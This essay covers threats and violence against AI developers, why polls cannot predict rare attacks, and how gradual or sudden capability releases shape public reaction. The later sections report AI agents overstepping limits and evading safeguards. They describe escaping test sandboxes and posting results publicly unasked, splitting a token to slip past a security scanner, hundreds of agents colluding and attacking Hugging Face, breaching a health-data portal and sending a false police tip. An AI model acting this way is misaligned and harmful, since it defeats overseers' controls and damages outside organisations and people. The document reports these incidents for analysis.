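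PauseAI may calm the people who come to its events but make those who only read its messages more afraid. A commentator quoted by KRDO said it was "not unusual" for such movements to "produce a radical flank", a small wing that uses more extreme tactics.

Even people who compare AI development to mass murder may choose nonviolent protest. Sam Kirchner of Stop AI said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence would amount to allowing the murder of everyone on earth. He was facing trial for nonviolently blocking OpenAI's doors. Techdirt reports that he disappeared in November 2025, on the morning he was due to speak to the press before his trial, and that a court issued a warrant for his arrest.

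The Lowy Institute says that groups like PauseAI and Stop AI reflect genuine public concern rather than extremism.

Some researchers put more of the blame on the AI industry. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, points out that many of the most apocalyptic warnings come from the industry's leaders. Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and Altman told senators that AI could "go quite wrong". She argues that people who expect the end of the world become more willing to take extreme action, and urges AI leaders to be open about risks without resorting to "doomerism".

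But Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Almost none of those about 100 million adults have attacked anyone because of that belief. Apocalyptic belief might still matter in a few cases, but it does not help identify who will become violent.

Her other example is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. Its leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. The dead include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, but no heads of AI companies. The case shows that people who fear AI can become violent, but it is weak evidence that fear of AI led them to attack these victims.

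In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports the complaint that AI companies can make people desperate by describing the spread of AI as both disruptive and inevitable. Il Post similarly says that executives built up fear and resentment by promoting AI as a replacement for workers in many fields.

None of the known cases fits this explanation well. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home asked others to join his movement and, in a letter, told Altman to redeem himself if he survived. Both would be odd if he thought nothing could stop AI. The person who left the note in Indianapolis seems to have opposed data centers, and local officials can stop those. The explanation may fit the online threats better, since Il Post attributes the growing hostility mostly to worries about jobs, the environment and social stability.

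Researchers can test whether executives' talk about AI is a major cause of threats, because that talk has recently changed. By June 2026, according to Il Post, executives had started to play down the disruption and reassure people. In September the heads of several companies warned of AI's dangers again. If such talk is a major cause, threats about jobs should have fallen over the summer, and threats from people afraid of extinction should have risen after the September warnings. Researchers could check both predictions with monthly counts of threats sorted by motive, which Liferaft may be able to produce.

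Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book about anti-technology extremism, blames the violence on the failure to regulate AI. He says in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* that when authorities don't act, the people affected will. If he is right, people who fear extinction should be more prone to violence than opponents of data centers, who can petition a council and often win a vote. There is only about one case of each, too few to show this. The shooting in Indianapolis suggests that giving people a say doesn't satisfy everyone, and some may turn to violence because they took part and lost.

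### Why polls can't predict rare violence

Even a poll that measured hostility perfectly would be little help in estimating how many people are close to violence. Suppose that hostility toward AI developers follows a bell curve, and that only people more than 4 standard deviations above average are dangerous. In a population of one million, that is 32 people. If the average then rises by 0.2 standard deviations, the number more than doubles, to 72.

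A modest shift in average opinion could more than double the number of dangerous people. In a poll, the same shift would raise the share of people above the old average from 50 to 58 percent, which is noticeable but not alarming.

Even if the average stays the same, the number of people beyond the same threshold rises from 32 to 70 if opinion becomes 5 percent more spread out, with friendly people getting friendlier and hostile people more hostile. The share of people more than one original standard deviation above the average would go from about 16 to 17 percent, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people couldn't reliably detect.

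The result also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Some curves look much like a bell curve in the middle but have more people at the extremes. The last row of this table uses one of them, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation.

| Shape of opinion | Change | Dangerous people per million, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Average rises by 0.2 standard deviations | 32 | 72 |
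| Bell curve | Spread grows by 5 percent | 32 | 70 |
| Curve with more extremes | Average rises by 0.2 standard deviations | About 3,100 | About 3,600 |

The rise in the average increases the number of dangerous people by 125 percent on the bell curve, but by only 16 percent on the other curve. We can't use surveys to determine which curve is closer to the truth, because they include almost nobody from the extremes. On the bell curve, a pollster would have to interview about 31,000 people to expect to find one of the 32 dangerous people in a million, and that person might not answer honestly.

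At least one assumption is wrong. With about 260 million American adults, 32 per million would be more than 8,000 dangerous people, and far fewer have attacked AI companies. The threshold may be much higher. At 5 standard deviations, about 75 people would exceed it, and the same rise in the average would nearly triple that number. Alternatively, extreme hostility may rarely be enough to make someone violent.

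The second explanation is consistent with the work of McCauley and Moskalenko, who treat radical opinion and radical action as separate. A week after UnitedHealthcare's chief executive was killed, an Emerson College poll found that 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. That share represents millions of people, almost none of whom have since attacked an executive.

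Attacks on AI companies and their staff may not rise and fall with public hostility. Someone who attacks because of psychosis or a personal grievance may not become more or less hostile as the public does. Attackers can also copy one another, so one heavily reported attack can lead to several more while public opinion stays the same.

Threats can increase without public opinion becoming more negative. Liferaft counted a sevenfold increase in threats between late February and May 2026, but Annenberg's panel became no more negative about AI's impact between its spring and summer waves that year. Anyone using that poll to forecast threats would have predicted no increase.

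Counting attacks isn't much better in the short run. If attacks happened independently at an average rate of one a year, 37 percent of years would have none and 26 percent would have two or more. A seemingly alarming rise from no attacks one year to two the next could easily happen with no change in the underlying danger.

### How companies and courts have responded

AI companies are spending more to protect their staff. According to AlterNet, SpaceX paid Musk's private security firm $4 million in one year, twice what it paid two years earlier, and major AI companies are hiring experts in national security and counterterrorism. Il Post reports that nearly 40 percent of leading technology companies disclosed spending on executive security in 2025, up from about 27 percent four years earlier.

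Most of that increase must have other causes, since it came before the attacks of April 2026 and covers technology companies in general. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive probably frightened many boards, and many people are hostile to Musk for reasons unrelated to AI.

The judge in the Altman case kept Moreno-Gama in custody and ordered him to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released. Discord banned Moreno-Gama. Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would deter others from similar acts.

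An attacker who can't reach a guarded chief executive may choose a researcher instead. Il Post reports that companies now also pay to protect less senior managers who are prominent or known for their central role in developing AI. They can't protect every employee, let alone every councilman who supports a data center.

Identifying attackers in advance would be cheaper, but it is extremely hard because they are so rare. Suppose one in a million people who post angrily about AI will attack someone. Even a monitoring system that caught 99 percent of future attackers and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 10,000 harmless people for every million it checked, along with, probably, the one attacker. PauseAI's moderators read the suspect's messages and found one ambiguous. After the attack, "it's time to actually act" sounds like a threat, but plenty of people have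 written much the same thing and then joined a peaceful march.

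## How the timing of capability demonstrations is thought to affect public reaction

AI developers largely decide when the public sees what their systems can do. They can release each improvement as it comes, or hold several back and reveal them together. People have argued for years about which approach would alarm the public more and whether that alarm would be bad.

### Small steps

OpenAI made the best-known case for small steps in a 2023 statement about its plans for AGI. It argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulations, so that society can work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI calls this policy *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that the developer and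 society can learn from each.

OpenAI restated the argument in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

Neither statement means that people will like AI developers more. Someone who has time to understand AI may come to hate it. But if people have already adjusted their jobs and laws to one system, they should have less to fear from a slightly better one.

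The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, found the 2025 statement confusing and asked what OpenAI meant by "continuous" progress in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025). Progress can be both continuous and very fast. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, they will be about ten times as long in a year. An engineer who uses AI every day would see gradual improvement, but someone who tries a chatbot once a year would see a big jump.

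Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks OpenAI's argument supports much slower development than OpenAI's own. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he argues that a developer who really wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and it was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander didn't think society had even partly adapted to any of them.

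Alexander guessed that OpenAI might reply that a responsible developer two years ahead of its rivals can slow down for two years without falling behind, and should wait to do so until AI is dangerous. Safety researchers would learn more from a dangerous system than from a chatbot that says rude things. Alexander doubted that the lead would last that long, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months.

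In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, as long as developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". That condition is hard to meet if each release also brings in money and customers.

### Getting used to it

Other critics worry that small steps will keep people too calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, describe how this could happen in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early. Others correctly dismiss it, and by the time the danger is real, they have learned to ignore that kind of warning. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that one of the company's AI systems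 was sentient.

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025) cites how little people have reacted so far. In 2010, according to the paper, people sometimes said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each incident was a little worse than the last, so none seemed like news.

But most people have probably never heard of these tests, so they can't have got used to them. The effect seems more likely among the journalists and officials who follow AI closely. People can also respond to an old warning, as PauseAI's new recruits did in September 2026.

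*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) argues that an event must be sudden and unexpected to change minds, because people get used to gradual change. It gives examples from outside the laboratory. Drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018 and again in 2024, which caused outrage in the region each time but no lasting response. Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots in Ukraine, and the press covered this as defense-industry news.

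A comparison in the same essay complicates this. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security community remember it. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to fuel shortages, panic buying and White House involvement, although the hackers never touched the pipeline's controls. Both attacks were sudden, but the second made a bigger impression because it disrupted more people's lives for longer, and perhaps also because those people were American.

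### One big shock

In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicted a more favorable response to a sudden advance. He hoped for an *AGI Sputnik moment*, a demonstration impressive enough to convince the public and private organizations that AGI was feasible. According to *AGI Sputnik Moment*, by Alex_Altair, pedrochaves and habryka, he expected funding to follow, as it did after the Soviet satellite in 1957, and wanted such a demonstration to help fund his own project, OpenCog. Goertzel and a colleague, Pitt, later argued that progress after such a demonstration would be so rapid that any attempt at regulation would be futile or dangerous. They wanted more research on AGI safety before such a moment.

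Hugo de Garis, who discussed "the Sputnik of AGI" with Goertzel in an interview, expected impressive machines to lead to assassinations. Such machines could both attract investment and provoke violence, because investors and the general public are different audiences. Fear can also bring in money, as it did when the original Sputnik, a rival's satellite, frightened Americans and they responded by building rockets.

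In 2023, Seth Herd hoped that frightening behavior by AI would make people more receptive to warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had just threatened some users, and Herd noticed that a few prominent skeptics were taking the dangers more seriously. One was Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, who worried that OpenAI and Microsoft had released their products too hastily. Herd welcomed the prospect of more scares, but thought safety advocates could easily lose the chance to persuade people by sounding too certain or implying that their listeners were idiots. He feared that AI would then divide the public as climate change had.

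Herd expected AI agents to cause the next scares. He later said that the agents had worked much less well than he expected, and the big scares from agents didn't come until 2026.

A scare can also lead people to demand more AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists hostility toward further development as a separate requirement for a warning shot, alongside suddenness and surprise, because many frightening events wouldn't produce that hostility. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, companies would offer AI for defense. If robots replace soldiers in battle, voters may want their own army to have robots too.

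Some people think the public doesn't need a shock. The essay *Warning shots* (2026) points out that governments recognized the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But those governments had physicists to advise them and a war to win. A commenter on the essay objected that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only after something visceral happens.

### A model of the disagreement

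A small model with invented numbers makes the dispute about timing more exact. Suppose AI improves by ten units, either in ten steps of one unit each or in one jump of ten. A step of size *s* provokes a reaction of

s^k

where *k* sets how strongly the reaction depends on the size of the step. If *k* is 1, a step twice as big provokes twice the reaction. If *k* is 2, it provokes four times the reaction. If *k* is 0.5, it provokes only about 1.4 times the reaction, because people respond mostly to the fact that something happened.

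| *k* | Ten small steps, reactions added up | One jump | Highest level during the small steps, if reactions halve between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | About 3 | Just under 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Just under 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | Just under 2 |

If reactions don't fade, the jump provokes 10^(k − 1) times as much reaction as the small steps combined, whatever units we use to measure progress. The small steps therefore provoke more reaction if *k* is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

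In the last column, reactions can fade between steps. If half of the existing reaction disappears before each new step, the level after successive steps is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2. The jump raises it to 10 if *k* is 1, and still raises it higher than the small steps do if *k* is 0.5. For the small steps to match the jump when *k* is 0.5, about 70 percent of the reaction would have to survive from each step to the next.

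OpenAI and the critics who worry that people overlook gradual change may be making the same prediction, that small steps in AI progress keep the public calm. They disagree about why, with OpenAI expecting people to adapt and the critics expecting them to stop paying attention.

Alexander's schedule, with long waits between releases, would keep the level even lower. If only a quarter of the reaction remained after each wait, the level would never exceed about 1.3. The Lemoine effect would also reduce the total, because each dismissed alarm weakens the response to the next one. If each step provoked 20 percent less reaction than the one before, ten small steps would add up to about 4.5 instead of 10, even if none of the reaction faded between steps.

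The level of hostility that matters depends on what the hostility is meant to achieve. Suppose a legislature will pass a law only if the level reaches 5. If *k* is 1 and reactions halve between steps, small steps will never reach that level. But a protest movement that needs a level of 1.5 year after year would do better with small steps, as long as they continued, because the level of 10 produced by the jump would fall to 1.25 after halving three times.

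The dispute about timing is therefore largely about the value of *k* and how fast reactions fade. The model does not cover whether the reaction is hostile, so Goertzel and Herd could agree that *k* is well above 1 and still expect opposite results. *s* also has to be the step that people notice, which was close to zero or even negative for the users whom GPT-5 disappointed.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

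OpenAI's first well-known attempt at a gradual release began in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. According to *Staged release*, it then released a version with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November.

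The press reacted before almost anyone could use the full GPT-2 model. RubicOnline (2026), a student newspaper, cites a *Guardian* headline, "Brace for the Robot Apocalypse". Other people were annoyed that they couldn't have the model, and Mowshowitz says they demanded the full version right away and that its eventual release did no apparent harm. The alarm followed a warning about what GPT-2 might do, so it is weak evidence of how people would have reacted to seeing the model do it.

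OpenAI now cites its handling of GPT-2 as a past mistake. In a 2025 statement, the company said it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting history (Fortune, 2025). He argued that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already iterative deployment (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). Brundage seems right, since OpenAI released four versions over nine months and studied misuse during that time. Mowshowitz adds that the caution looks silly only in hindsight.

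ChatGPT, by contrast, reached a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022, according to United Nations University's *The Great AI Release*. It was a modest step for researchers who already used language models, but much larger for people who had never talked to a computer.

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) compared Swiss opinion before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, asking how acceptable it would be to use AI in seven kinds of decision. Acceptance fell significantly in four. The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and the share that wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18 to 26 percent.

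Both surveys gave people the same definition of AI, with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, so the second survey hadn't switched to asking about chatbots, although people may still have been thinking of ChatGPT. Other events in the 17 months between the surveys could also have affected the answers. The share of Swiss news that mentioned AI tripled, and GPT-4 and the public warnings about extinction came out before the second survey. People can also reject AI as a judge or a doctor without feeling any hostility toward OpenAI.

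Although ChatGPT wasn't AGI, it also had the effect Goertzel had hoped a striking demonstration would have. Mowshowitz calls it a "starting gun" for spending on AI and says it greatly increased the capital available to OpenAI. Pew's measure of concern among Americans jumped over the same months, so ChatGPT seems to have worried the public as well as attracted investors.

### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organizations access to the model so that they could fix flaws before attackers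 found them. RubicOnline reports that Mythos had also escaped from a closed test environment when researchers asked it to try, and had then posted details of the escape on public websites without being asked.

People who follow AI disagreed about whether Mythos was a big step. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that Anthropic's previous model had already found more than 500 such flaws, and that the score on one cybersecurity benchmark rose only from 66.6 to 83.1 percent. But those scores also mean that Mythos failed about half as often, so the same result can look like a small step or a large one. In the model above, two people can therefore disagree about *s* whether or not they agree about *k*.

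Mathew Ingram writes in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that reactions to Anthropic's announcements almost always fall into two camps, one that thinks everyone is going to die and one that thinks the company is advertising. Some people were in neither camp, including the programmer Simon Willison, who found the security risks credible and considered the delay a reasonable trade-off.

Most of the public may not have noticed the Mythos announcement. Two weeks later, half of American adults told pollsters they weren't familiar with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Verasight, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026). Annenberg's panel was no more negative about AI's impact that summer than it had been before the announcement. The attack on Sam Altman's home came three days after the announcement, but the suspect had called for action four months earlier.

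Some people may have reacted by trying Anthropic's products. In three surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in March and April, the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0 percent, then 4.4 percent, then 4.3 percent. Claude was the only AI service with a statistically significant rise, but the rise was barely significant, and testing several services can easily produce one such result by chance. Anthropic's dispute with the military could also have attracted users.

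Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a version called Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but passes risky questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. The public therefore got most of the model's intelligence but still had to rely on Anthropic's claims about the abilities that had made it frightening.

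### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, the public began to learn that AI agents had been escaping from tests and breaking into other organizations' computers. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. It spent an hour finding a hole in the software that confined it, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In another test, a security scanner stopped the model from using a password-like token, so the model split the token into two pieces the scanner wouldn't recognize.

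OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". In one sense it did, because engineers found the problem during limited internal use and had time to fix it before giving more people access. But the public learned about it all at once, several weeks after OpenAI had paused the model, built new safeguards and restored access. OpenAI's 2023 argument was about giving society time to adapt, and internal testing can't do that unless the company reports what happens as it goes.

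A more serious incident that month involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on a message board they weren't meant to have, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between July 30 and September 9, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

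These incidents came closer than any earlier ones to the scares Herd had expected. *Warning shots* counts the Hugging Face attack as a less harmful warning shot that could still draw attention to the danger. It also reports that concern grew very fast in 2026, but that this growth began in January, six months before the attack.

The recorded reaction was uneven. Sign-ups to PauseAI surged in September, when both the hacks and the warnings from Anthropic's staff were in the news. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that weak safeguards had made it foreseeable (Los Angeles Times 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Yet Quinnipiac's poll at the end of September found slightly fewer people expecting AI to harm them than in March.

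Perhaps the break-ins didn't disrupt enough people's lives to change average opinion. AI had clearly carried out the Hugging Face attack in July. Hackers also disrupted water utilities in Minnesota that month, which affected ordinary people and was much more like the Colonial Pipeline attack, but *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. So the public had no clear example that month of an AI attack that affected ordinary people.

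### Holding back and owning up late

Withholding a model can make people suspicious of its developer. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus accuses Anthropic of a routine of "scare, hype, release". He points out that Amodei and other Anthropic founders worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, and says they have been doing the same thing for seven years. In 2023, Marcus was alarmed that companies were releasing AI too hastily, so developers can apparently lose his trust by releasing a model quickly or by holding it back.

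Marcus's suspicion is understandable, but a later release doesn't prove that the original warning was insincere. Anthropic said in April that it wanted to release models like Mythos once it had better safeguards. It said in a later update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. Fable 5, released in June, came with new ones. If they work, the delay served its purpose. If people can easily get around them, then the April warning was exaggerated or the June release was reckless, and Marcus would have a good case either way.

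Public reaction also depends on whether a company announces that it is holding something back. People knew about Mythos during the nine weeks when they couldn't use it. If a company instead hides ten steps of progress and a leak reveals them all at once, the public sees gradual progress as a single jump, and the concealment gives people a new reason to be angry.

Late disclosure of an incident combines the same two problems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay may have contributed to his anger, but a breach of health data would probably have angered him anyway.

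A case in Philadelphia separates delay from harm better. In July, Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it did little damage, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026). Their complaint was about this delay and not about when advanced AI will arrive, so it belongs in *c*.

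These officials' own systems were involved, so they had more reason than most people to care about being told. Researchers could test whether the public cares by describing the same harmless incident to two random groups, telling one that the company reported it within two days and the other that it took two months. Any difference in trust would be due to the delay, or to what people inferred from it about the company.

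### Why the cases can't isolate timing

GPT-2 came out in stages, ChatGPT came out at once, Anthropic announced Mythos and held it back, and the break-ins became public after a delay. It is hard to tell how much the timing affected public anger, because these cases differ in many other ways. Almost nobody could use GPT-2, millions of people used ChatGPT, and the break-ins would have been crimes if a person had committed them. The cases also span seven years, during which the public's idea of AI changed greatly.

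Developers don't time demonstrations at random. Anthropic, for example, held back its Mythos model because it thought the model was dangerous. If people are more alarmed by models that companies withhold, the cause could be the danger of those models rather than the withholding.

No one can observe what would have happened with different timing, either. Some people in AI safety have suggested that holding ChatGPT back until 2023 and launching it with GPT-4 would have delayed the race between companies by a few months and still alerted the public, because the bigger shock would have made up for the wait. This argument assumes that *k* is above 1, which may be right.

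Even the clearest change in opinion is consistent with opposite assumptions about how quickly public reactions fade. Concern in Pew's surveys jumped around the time of ChatGPT's release and then stayed level. The first shock may have lasted, with later advances adding nothing, or it may have faded quickly while each new advance made up for the loss, just as small steps keep the level near 2 in the model. Polls would look the same in both cases until AI progress stopped for a while.

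An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could take a task that AI has gradually learned to do, such as building a working app from a description, and record ten successive models attempting it. One randomly assigned group would watch one recording a week for ten weeks. The other would watch the oldest model in the first week, unrelated videos for eight weeks, and the newest model in the last. Both groups would see the same overall progress. If the second group were more hostile to developers at the end, sudden progress would have provoked more hostility than gradual progress. Asking everyone again a month later would show how much of the difference had faded.
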